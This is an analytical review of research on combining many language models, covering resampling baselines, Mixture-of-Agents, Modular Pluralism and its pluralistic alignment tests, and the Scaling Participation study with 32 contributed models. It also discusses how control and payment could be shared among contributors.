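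Models pick tokens partly at random, so a model that fails a problem once may solve it the next time. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was the group's first paper to compare emergence with repeated attempts. Its systems, built from up to 32 models, solved over 15% of the problems that all the models had failed. The baseline, 32 samples from the best single model, gave 0.84%, 2.27% and 3.69% on three datasets.

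The paper describes this baseline in two ways. In the main text, the figures are the share of the *unsolved* problems that resampling solved, which would make them directly comparable with the 15%. In the chart's caption, they are the improvement in performance from one sample to 32, which suggests a share of *all* the problems. The second reading could erase the gap. If a test has 1,000 problems and every model fails the same 100, a gain of 2% of all problems is 20 problems. In the extreme case where all 20 were among those 100, resampling would have solved 20% of the unsolved problems, which is more than the 15%.

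Resampling only the best model is also too weak a test on either reading. The best model has the highest average, but another model may be better on a particular question. For example, a specialist might solve a certain problem in half of its attempts, while the other 31 models, including the best one, never solve it. Half the time, the problem will be recorded as one that no model can solve. Drawing 32 more samples from the best model will never solve it, but running the whole pool again will produce a correct answer half the time. A fairer baseline would resample every model, with as many calls as the collaboration uses, and pick an answer by vote.

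Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran this kind of baseline for debate, though they measured overall accuracy rather than emergence. They formed 80 teams of three different small models. Each team debated for three rounds, producing nine answers, and the researchers compared the result with a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same three models. Debate scored 88.4% and the vote 89.4%, so debate gave no gain in accuracy over voting with the same number of answers. Debate did correct some errors, and mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. The result does not cover methods that train the models, such as Model Swarms and Sparta Alignment, so the emergence figures for those methods still need a whole-pool baseline.

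### One strong model, sampled many times

The resampling problem leads to the broader objection that a system that generates six answers might do better to take all six from its best model.

The debate began with *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). In its method, several models answer a request, and further models are given those answers and write new ones. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with GPT-4's, a mixture of open models scored 65.1% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.5%. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the variety of models was responsible for the high score. Six answers from the strongest of six models, combined by another model, scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for a mixture of all six.

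Their explanation is that mixing models adds variety but usually brings in weaker ones. Across about 70 mixtures, higher average accuracy and more varied answers both predicted better results, but accuracy was the stronger predictor. On competition mathematics problems, an increase of one standard deviation in accuracy was associated with a gain of 4.7 points, and the same increase in variety with a gain of 2.8.

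In another experiment, Li and colleagues used three specialised models, one each for general knowledge, code and mathematics. The best of 13 mixtures averaged 60.04 across three tests, slightly above the 59.69 from repeated sampling when one model had to handle all three. Repeated sampling from the right specialist for each test averaged 62.73. That higher score is weaker evidence against collaboration than it looks, because picking a specialist for each test is routing, which the group's position paper counts as API-level collaboration.

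Later work has examined when mixing models helps. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) attributes the conflicting results to the step that combines the answers. A varied set of answers helps only if this step is good enough at recognising the right one, and neither of the earlier studies varied this step. The choice of models matters too. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro improved little on the better of the two, while bringing in a fine-tuned open model produced more than four times the gain. The best mix gave that model 56% of the weight. For requests with many good answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that a router that picks one or two models per request improved coverage of high-quality responses.

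The group answers the objection that extra samples explain all the gains by fixing the number of models in the pool and varying how different they are, as in the MoCo experiment with eight models. In *Scaling Participation*, Feng and colleagues repeated the test with outside researchers' models and averaged the results of four collaboration methods. Going from one distinct model to eight raised performance by 14.5%. This counts against the objection, though one of the four methods, Model Swarms, can't improve a pool of identical models at all.

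Another comparison used pools of eight distinct models, some with more varied answers than others. This is a cleaner test of diversity because no pool was weakened by repeated models, and the gain from greater diversity was only 3.8%. Diversity seems to help, but by much less than the comparisons with repeated models suggest. None of these experiments tests the rival method that Li and colleagues proposed, which is to sample the strongest model for each task repeatedly and have a good aggregator combine the answers.

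### Cost, and turning the system back into one model

With 32 models, multi-agent refinement makes 65 model calls to answer one question. A model produced by Model Swarms makes only one, but the search beforehand is much longer. With 20 models, 200 validation questions and 50 rounds, it requires up to 200,000 answers for one task and one combination of coefficients. Skipping some of the scoring made the search up to 80% faster but reduced performance by 6.0% on average.

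In *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems*, Feng, Panaganti and colleagues (2026) tried to get the benefit of a text-level system while running only one model. The models first collaborate to answer a set of training questions. Each model then trains on the joint answers, which is called distillation, and the improved models collaborate again. After up to three rounds, individual models had improved by 8.0% on average and the collaborative systems by 14.9%.

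Training every model on the same answers risks making them alike, which would undermine the next round of collaboration. The researchers therefore tried training on an equal mix of the system's answers, the best model's answers and each model's own answers. This did 4.67% better than training on the system's answers alone. Of the types of collaboration, routing and merging worked best as teachers, and averaging the models' token probabilities worked worst.

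In one experiment, three general-purpose models debated and trained in this way. The best individual model's score rose from 81.69% to 84.26% on competition mathematics and from 32.75% to 35.00% on TheoremQA, a test of university-level science and mathematics. When the improved models debated, they scored 80.13% and 32.75%, so the best model did better alone on both tests. On 99 graduate-level science questions, debate still answered four more correctly than the best model alone.

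Distillation doesn't always capture what a pool can do. *Scaling Participation* also tested a single 7-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of all 32 models at once. That model did worse in all five areas than weight-level methods that first distilled each contributor into its own copy of the same base model and then combined the copies.

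## Representing different values and letting many parties contribute

The third gap described in the position paper is that a single model favours majority views and gives its users no say in its development. Feng and colleagues propose to address both problems by letting everyone contribute a model. Their proposal has three aims: pluralism, meaning that a system's answers reflect differing values; participation, meaning that outside parties contribute models to the system; and shared control, meaning that many parties decide what goes into the system and what it may do.

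Pluralism, participation and shared control can each exist without the other two. A company could achieve pluralism alone by training one model to present several sides of every moral question, while keeping development and control to itself. There would be participation alone if thirty laboratories gave that company models that all excel at mathematics and all reflect the same outlook. The members of a cooperative would have shared control alone if they voted to license one model and have it give a single official answer to every disputed question. The group has tested pluralism and participation, but not shared control.

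### Plugging communities into a model

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) pairs a large model with six small "community" models. Each community model is a copy of Mistral-7B with a LoRA adapter, trained on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news outlets or social media. All six generate comments on the user's question, such as whether it is acceptable to refuse a vaccination, and the large model then uses the comments in one of three modes.

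In Overton mode, the answer should cover every reasonable view. (The Overton window is the range of opinions the public considers acceptable.) The large model summarises all six comments, so its answer might mention the patient's health, personal autonomy and the duty to protect others.

In steerable mode, the answer should follow a viewpoint the user names. If the user asks for an answer that puts autonomy first, the large model picks the comment that best reflects autonomy and bases its answer on that comment alone.

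In distributional mode, the probabilities of the possible answers should match the division of opinion in a population. The large model reads one community's comment at a time and gives a probability for each answer. The system takes a weighted average, *d* = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>*, where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the set of probabilities after comment *i* and *w<sub>i</sub>* is that community's share of the population. If three communities make up 40%, 35% and 25% of a country, and their comments lead to probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5 for "acceptable", the weighted average is 0.08 + 0.245 + 0.125 = 0.45.

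The researchers compared this system with the large model alone, the same model with an instruction to reflect diverse values, and a router that forwards one community model's comment. The table shows Modular Pluralism's score and the best competing score on three of the six tests. In Value Kaleidoscope, the model must decide whether a given value supports an action, opposes it or could do either. In OpinionQA, it must pick the most common survey answer among a group of Americans. GlobalOpinionQA measures the distance between the model's probabilities and a country's survey results, where zero is a perfect match.

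| Test | Llama2-13B, best rival | Llama2-13B, Modular Pluralism | ChatGPT, best rival | ChatGPT, Modular Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope (% correct) | 37.7 | 52.2 | 65.9 | 73.0 |
| OpinionQA (% correct) | 45.6 | 50.8 | 53.1 | 56.4 |
| GlobalOpinionQA (distance) | 0.295 | 0.274 | 0.335 | 0.274 |

Modular Pluralism also did better on a fourth test, which used moral dilemmas. The other two tests evaluated Overton mode. In one, software checked how many of the values listed for a situation appeared in the response. Modular Pluralism covered 27.8% more than the best rival with one model and 50.3% more with the other. These are relative gains from a low base. With ChatGPT, the responses covered 29% of the listed values, or 38% when the pool also included community models for the cultures of different continents. In the other, human annotators and GPT-4 both judged Modular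 Pluralism's responses better than those of every rival.

Modular Pluralism worked much better for some countries than for others. Averaged over the models, it reduced the distance from survey answers by 25.8% for the United States but only 9.3% for Nigeria, probably because the community models had learned mostly from American sources. With Llama2-13B, instructing the model to reflect diverse values brought it closer to Nigerian opinion (a distance of 0.260) than Modular Pluralism did (0.296). Adding a model trained on African cultural norms reduced the distance for African countries by 6.7%, and adding one trained on Asian norms reduced it for Asian countries by 5.2%.

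Modular Pluralism aims to represent many values, but a single team developed it. The researchers chose the communities, used existing collections of text to represent them, and trained every model.

### Is it better than asking for several views?

In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) tested the same community models on nearly 19,000 health-related situations and questions, drawn partly from Value Kaleidoscope, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, but got very different results. In Overton mode, responses covered more values when the model was simply instructed to include diverse views than when it used Modular Pluralism. This held for the chat versions of all eight models tested. ChatGPT's responses covered 32.2% of the values with the instruction, 18.1% with Modular Pluralism and 26.7% with neither. Modular Pluralism also did poorly in steerable mode, but it was more competitive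 in distributional mode, where it came first in some cases.

The Overton scores exaggerate the difference. The software checks each sentence separately for a match, which favours long answers. Modular Pluralism's answers with ChatGPT averaged about five sentences, compared with twelve for answers produced with the instruction. Human annotators rated Modular Pluralism more favourably than GPT-4 did, but they did not clearly prefer it either.

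Shetty and colleagues also found that values were lost at two stages. The community models' comments together covered 47.8% of the listed values, so more than half were missing before the large model wrote its summary. The chat models' final answers covered between 15% and 25%, a further drop of half to two-thirds at the summary stage. The researchers then replaced the six community models with six copies of Mistral-7B that differed only in the role each was told to play. These covered 44.2%, and ten such copies covered 49.4%. On this measure, prompting one model in several ways worked about as well as training several, which weakens the case that pluralism needs separately trained models.

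None of the six community models specialised in health. The method's main claimed advantage is that anyone can add a model for a missing community, so a pool built for health might do better. But the large model would still summarise the pool's comments, and better comments would help little if the summary left them out.

### How varied are the models' ideas?

Pooling existing general-purpose models, instead of training community models, may not provide different outlooks. The "Artificial Hivemind" finding is that different models give similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 mostly newer models and also found that most answers (80.5%) used a river,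 but they found the rest scattered over many rare ideas instead of forming a second group.

The difference matters for the choice of collaboration method because a majority vote would return the river metaphor almost every time, whereas a summary in Overton mode could include the rare ideas too. Prompts that asked for originality made the most common idea less dominant but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas. People also compare time to a river, and neither study has a human baseline to show whether models are narrower than people. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect one, but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

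Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each of 750 answers. Scores from reward models and judge models matched the average human rating less well when the raters disagreed. Automatic scoring is therefore less reliable on the questions where pluralism matters most, and the group's next system depends on such scoring for some of its largest gains.

### A system built from other people's models

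In *Scaling Participation*, Feng and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained, whereas they had previously trained their own. They asked 236 researchers for models and received 61, most of them small. They ranked these on a separate set of questions, kept the top 32, and combined some or all of them using 14 existing methods, including routing and Model Swarms. They tested the combinations on 15 tasks in five areas and compared them with other models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which has 2.38 times as many parameters as all 32 contributed models together.

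The best combined systems beat the strongest baselines by up to 15.42% on average (95% confidence interval: 10.09% to 21.13%). The table shows the best system in each area with 32 models. The leads in the last column average 16.6%, slightly more than the 15.42% figure.

| Area | Strongest baseline | Best combined system | Relative lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 0.785 | 0.813 (Model Swarms) | 3.5% |
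| Reasoning | 0.757 | 0.797 (multi-agent refine) | 5.2% |
| Knowledge | 0.348 | 0.370 (Model Swarms) | 6.3% |
| Safety | 0.566 | 0.690 (Model Swarms) | 21.9% |
| Instruction following | 8.36 | 12.22 (Sparta Alignment) | 46.2% |

More than half of the total comes from instruction following, where a percentage means little because the scores come from a reward model whose scale has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would leave the ranking of answers unchanged but shrink the lead from 46% to 21%. This area therefore doesn't belong in an average of percentages, and without it the average lead is 9.2%. The improvement in instruction following still seems real, since results from other judge models mostly support it, as do those from a test that software can mark without a judge.

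The researchers expected the combined systems to be especially good at representing human diversity. On Value Kaleidoscope, Model Swarms scored 77.30%, compared with 56.30% for Llama 3.1 405B, 55.20% for DeepSeek-V2 and 53.70% for the best contributed model. Always giving the most common answer would score 50.50%, less than six points below either of the two large models.

Their scores are suspiciously low. In the *Modular Pluralism* tests, ChatGPT alone scored 84.0% on this task with two options and 60.0% with three. The two papers may have used different questions, but a stronger baseline would probably have narrowed the gap. The task also tests skill at judging how a given value bears on a situation, and a single merged model can have that skill without reflecting the values of anyone who contributed to it. On CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, the best system led by much less,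 68.6% to 64.8%.

### Does the variety of contributors help?

Results were 18.0% better with one model from each of eight institutions than with eight models from the University of Washington. They were 18.8% better with two American and six foreign models than with eight American ones.

Some of the 18.0% difference in the institutional comparison may reflect model quality rather than diversity. The researchers filled each pool by working down their ranking, so a pool of eight models from one university probably includes weaker models than a pool of the best model from each of eight institutions. Choosing pools with more varied answers gained only 3.8%, which also suggests that quality explains part of the difference.

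On one set of open-ended questions, the pool's answers varied more than a single model's. Answers from different models matched 42.4% of the time, while repeated answers from one model matched 56.7% of the time. The researchers calculated that the 32 models showed as much variety as about 21 fully independent models on that set, but only as much as about 9 on another.

There is also good evidence that contributors gain access to a better system than the model they put in. Thirty paid annotators compared the combined system with a contributor's own model, without knowing which was which. They preferred the system in 70.8% of 2,250 judgments and the contributor's model in 10.9%, and called the rest ties. But the contributor's model is small, so this result is only weak evidence about whether anyone would choose the system over a leading commercial model.

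### Newer rivals, extra training and cost

Most of the contributed models build on base models from 2024, and the researchers chose baselines from the same period. An appendix compares the best combined systems with four newer open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. The combined systems beat all four on five of the 15 tasks, mainly in factual recall, safety and open-ended requests. The newer models led on tasks that depend heavily on reasoning, such as mathematics. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as judges but not as competitors, so the results don't show how the combined systems compare with the strongest closed models.

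Some of the systems also had training that the baselines lacked. The weight-level methods needed models with the same architecture, so the researchers collected each contributed model's answers to 12,325 questions from the tasks' training sets and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each model's answers. Model Swarms, the best method overall, therefore combined 32 Qwen copies instead of the contributors' own models, and all of the copies had been trained on the same kinds of question as the test.

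To partly address this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B on 10,751 training examples. It improved in four of the five areas but stayed behind the best combined system in all of them, so training is unlikely to explain the whole lead. The comparison is unequal, though, because the fine-tuning made only one pass through the data and trained a number of parameters equal to just 0.15% of the model's total.

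The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. Once built, a Model Swarms system uses about one seventy-sixth as much per question as Llama 3.1 405B. Multi-agent refine and LLM Blender, two text-level methods, use more than ten times as much as the 405B model and on average do no better. Model Swarms also replaces the contributed models with distilled copies and merges the copies, so individual contributions are hardest to recognise in the system that needs the least computation.

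Every contributor was an academic researcher who took part by agreeing to the use of a model they had already released. A small extra experiment used four models, including two multilingual ones and one from a non-profit institute. It showed that such models can work together, but it had no matched pool without them, so it can't show what they added. Neither experiment included the kind of user the position paper is concerned with, someone who is badly served by current models and can't train one.

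### Who decides

Feng and colleagues state that their systems were "assembled and operated centrally, by us". For example, they left 29 of the 61 models out of the main experiments because of their test scores. But when they measured how much each of 16 models added to a combined system, they found no consistent link with how well the model did alone. Selecting contributors by test score may therefore exclude useful ones.

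Including a model in the pool doesn't guarantee that it will influence the output either. One method had every model answer and then selected the most confident answer. With 32 models available, it selected answers from only 6 to 21 of them, depending on the task, and a single model supplied between 47% and 98% of the selected answers.

The researchers suggest several ways to share control but have not tried any of them. Contributors could set conditions on the use of their models or withdraw them, and the operator would rebuild the system without the withdrawn models. This is easy with a router, where the operator only has to drop the model from a list, but a merged model would need merging again. Since the contributed models are already public, a contributor would often depend on the operator's willingness to honour the request.

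Contributed models could also vote. The researchers point to WeBuildAI, an earlier system in which a component for each stakeholder ranks the options and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. If three models rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then B wins with seven points to A's six, so the rule can favour a compromise over a bare majority's first choice. But no experiment has tested whether a model would rank the options as its contributor would.

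The researchers suggest paying contributors by the Shapley value, which credits each one with their average marginal contribution over every order in which the contributors could join. Suppose model A alone earns 60, model B alone earns 50, and together they earn 80. A adds 60 if it joins first and 30 if it joins second, so its share is 45. B adds 50 or 20, so its share is 35. An exact calculation for 32 models would involve more than four billion combinations, so any real scheme would need an approximation. It would also need a measure of success other than average performance, because a model for a small community improves few answers overall and would earn little, even though its makers are the people whom participation is meant to bring in.

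Harmful contributions can degrade these systems, especially those that pick one model per query. An open system would therefore need someone to screen contributions, and whoever did the screening would also decide whose models are included. The researchers leave open who should do this and who would be responsible if a system with many contributors caused harm.
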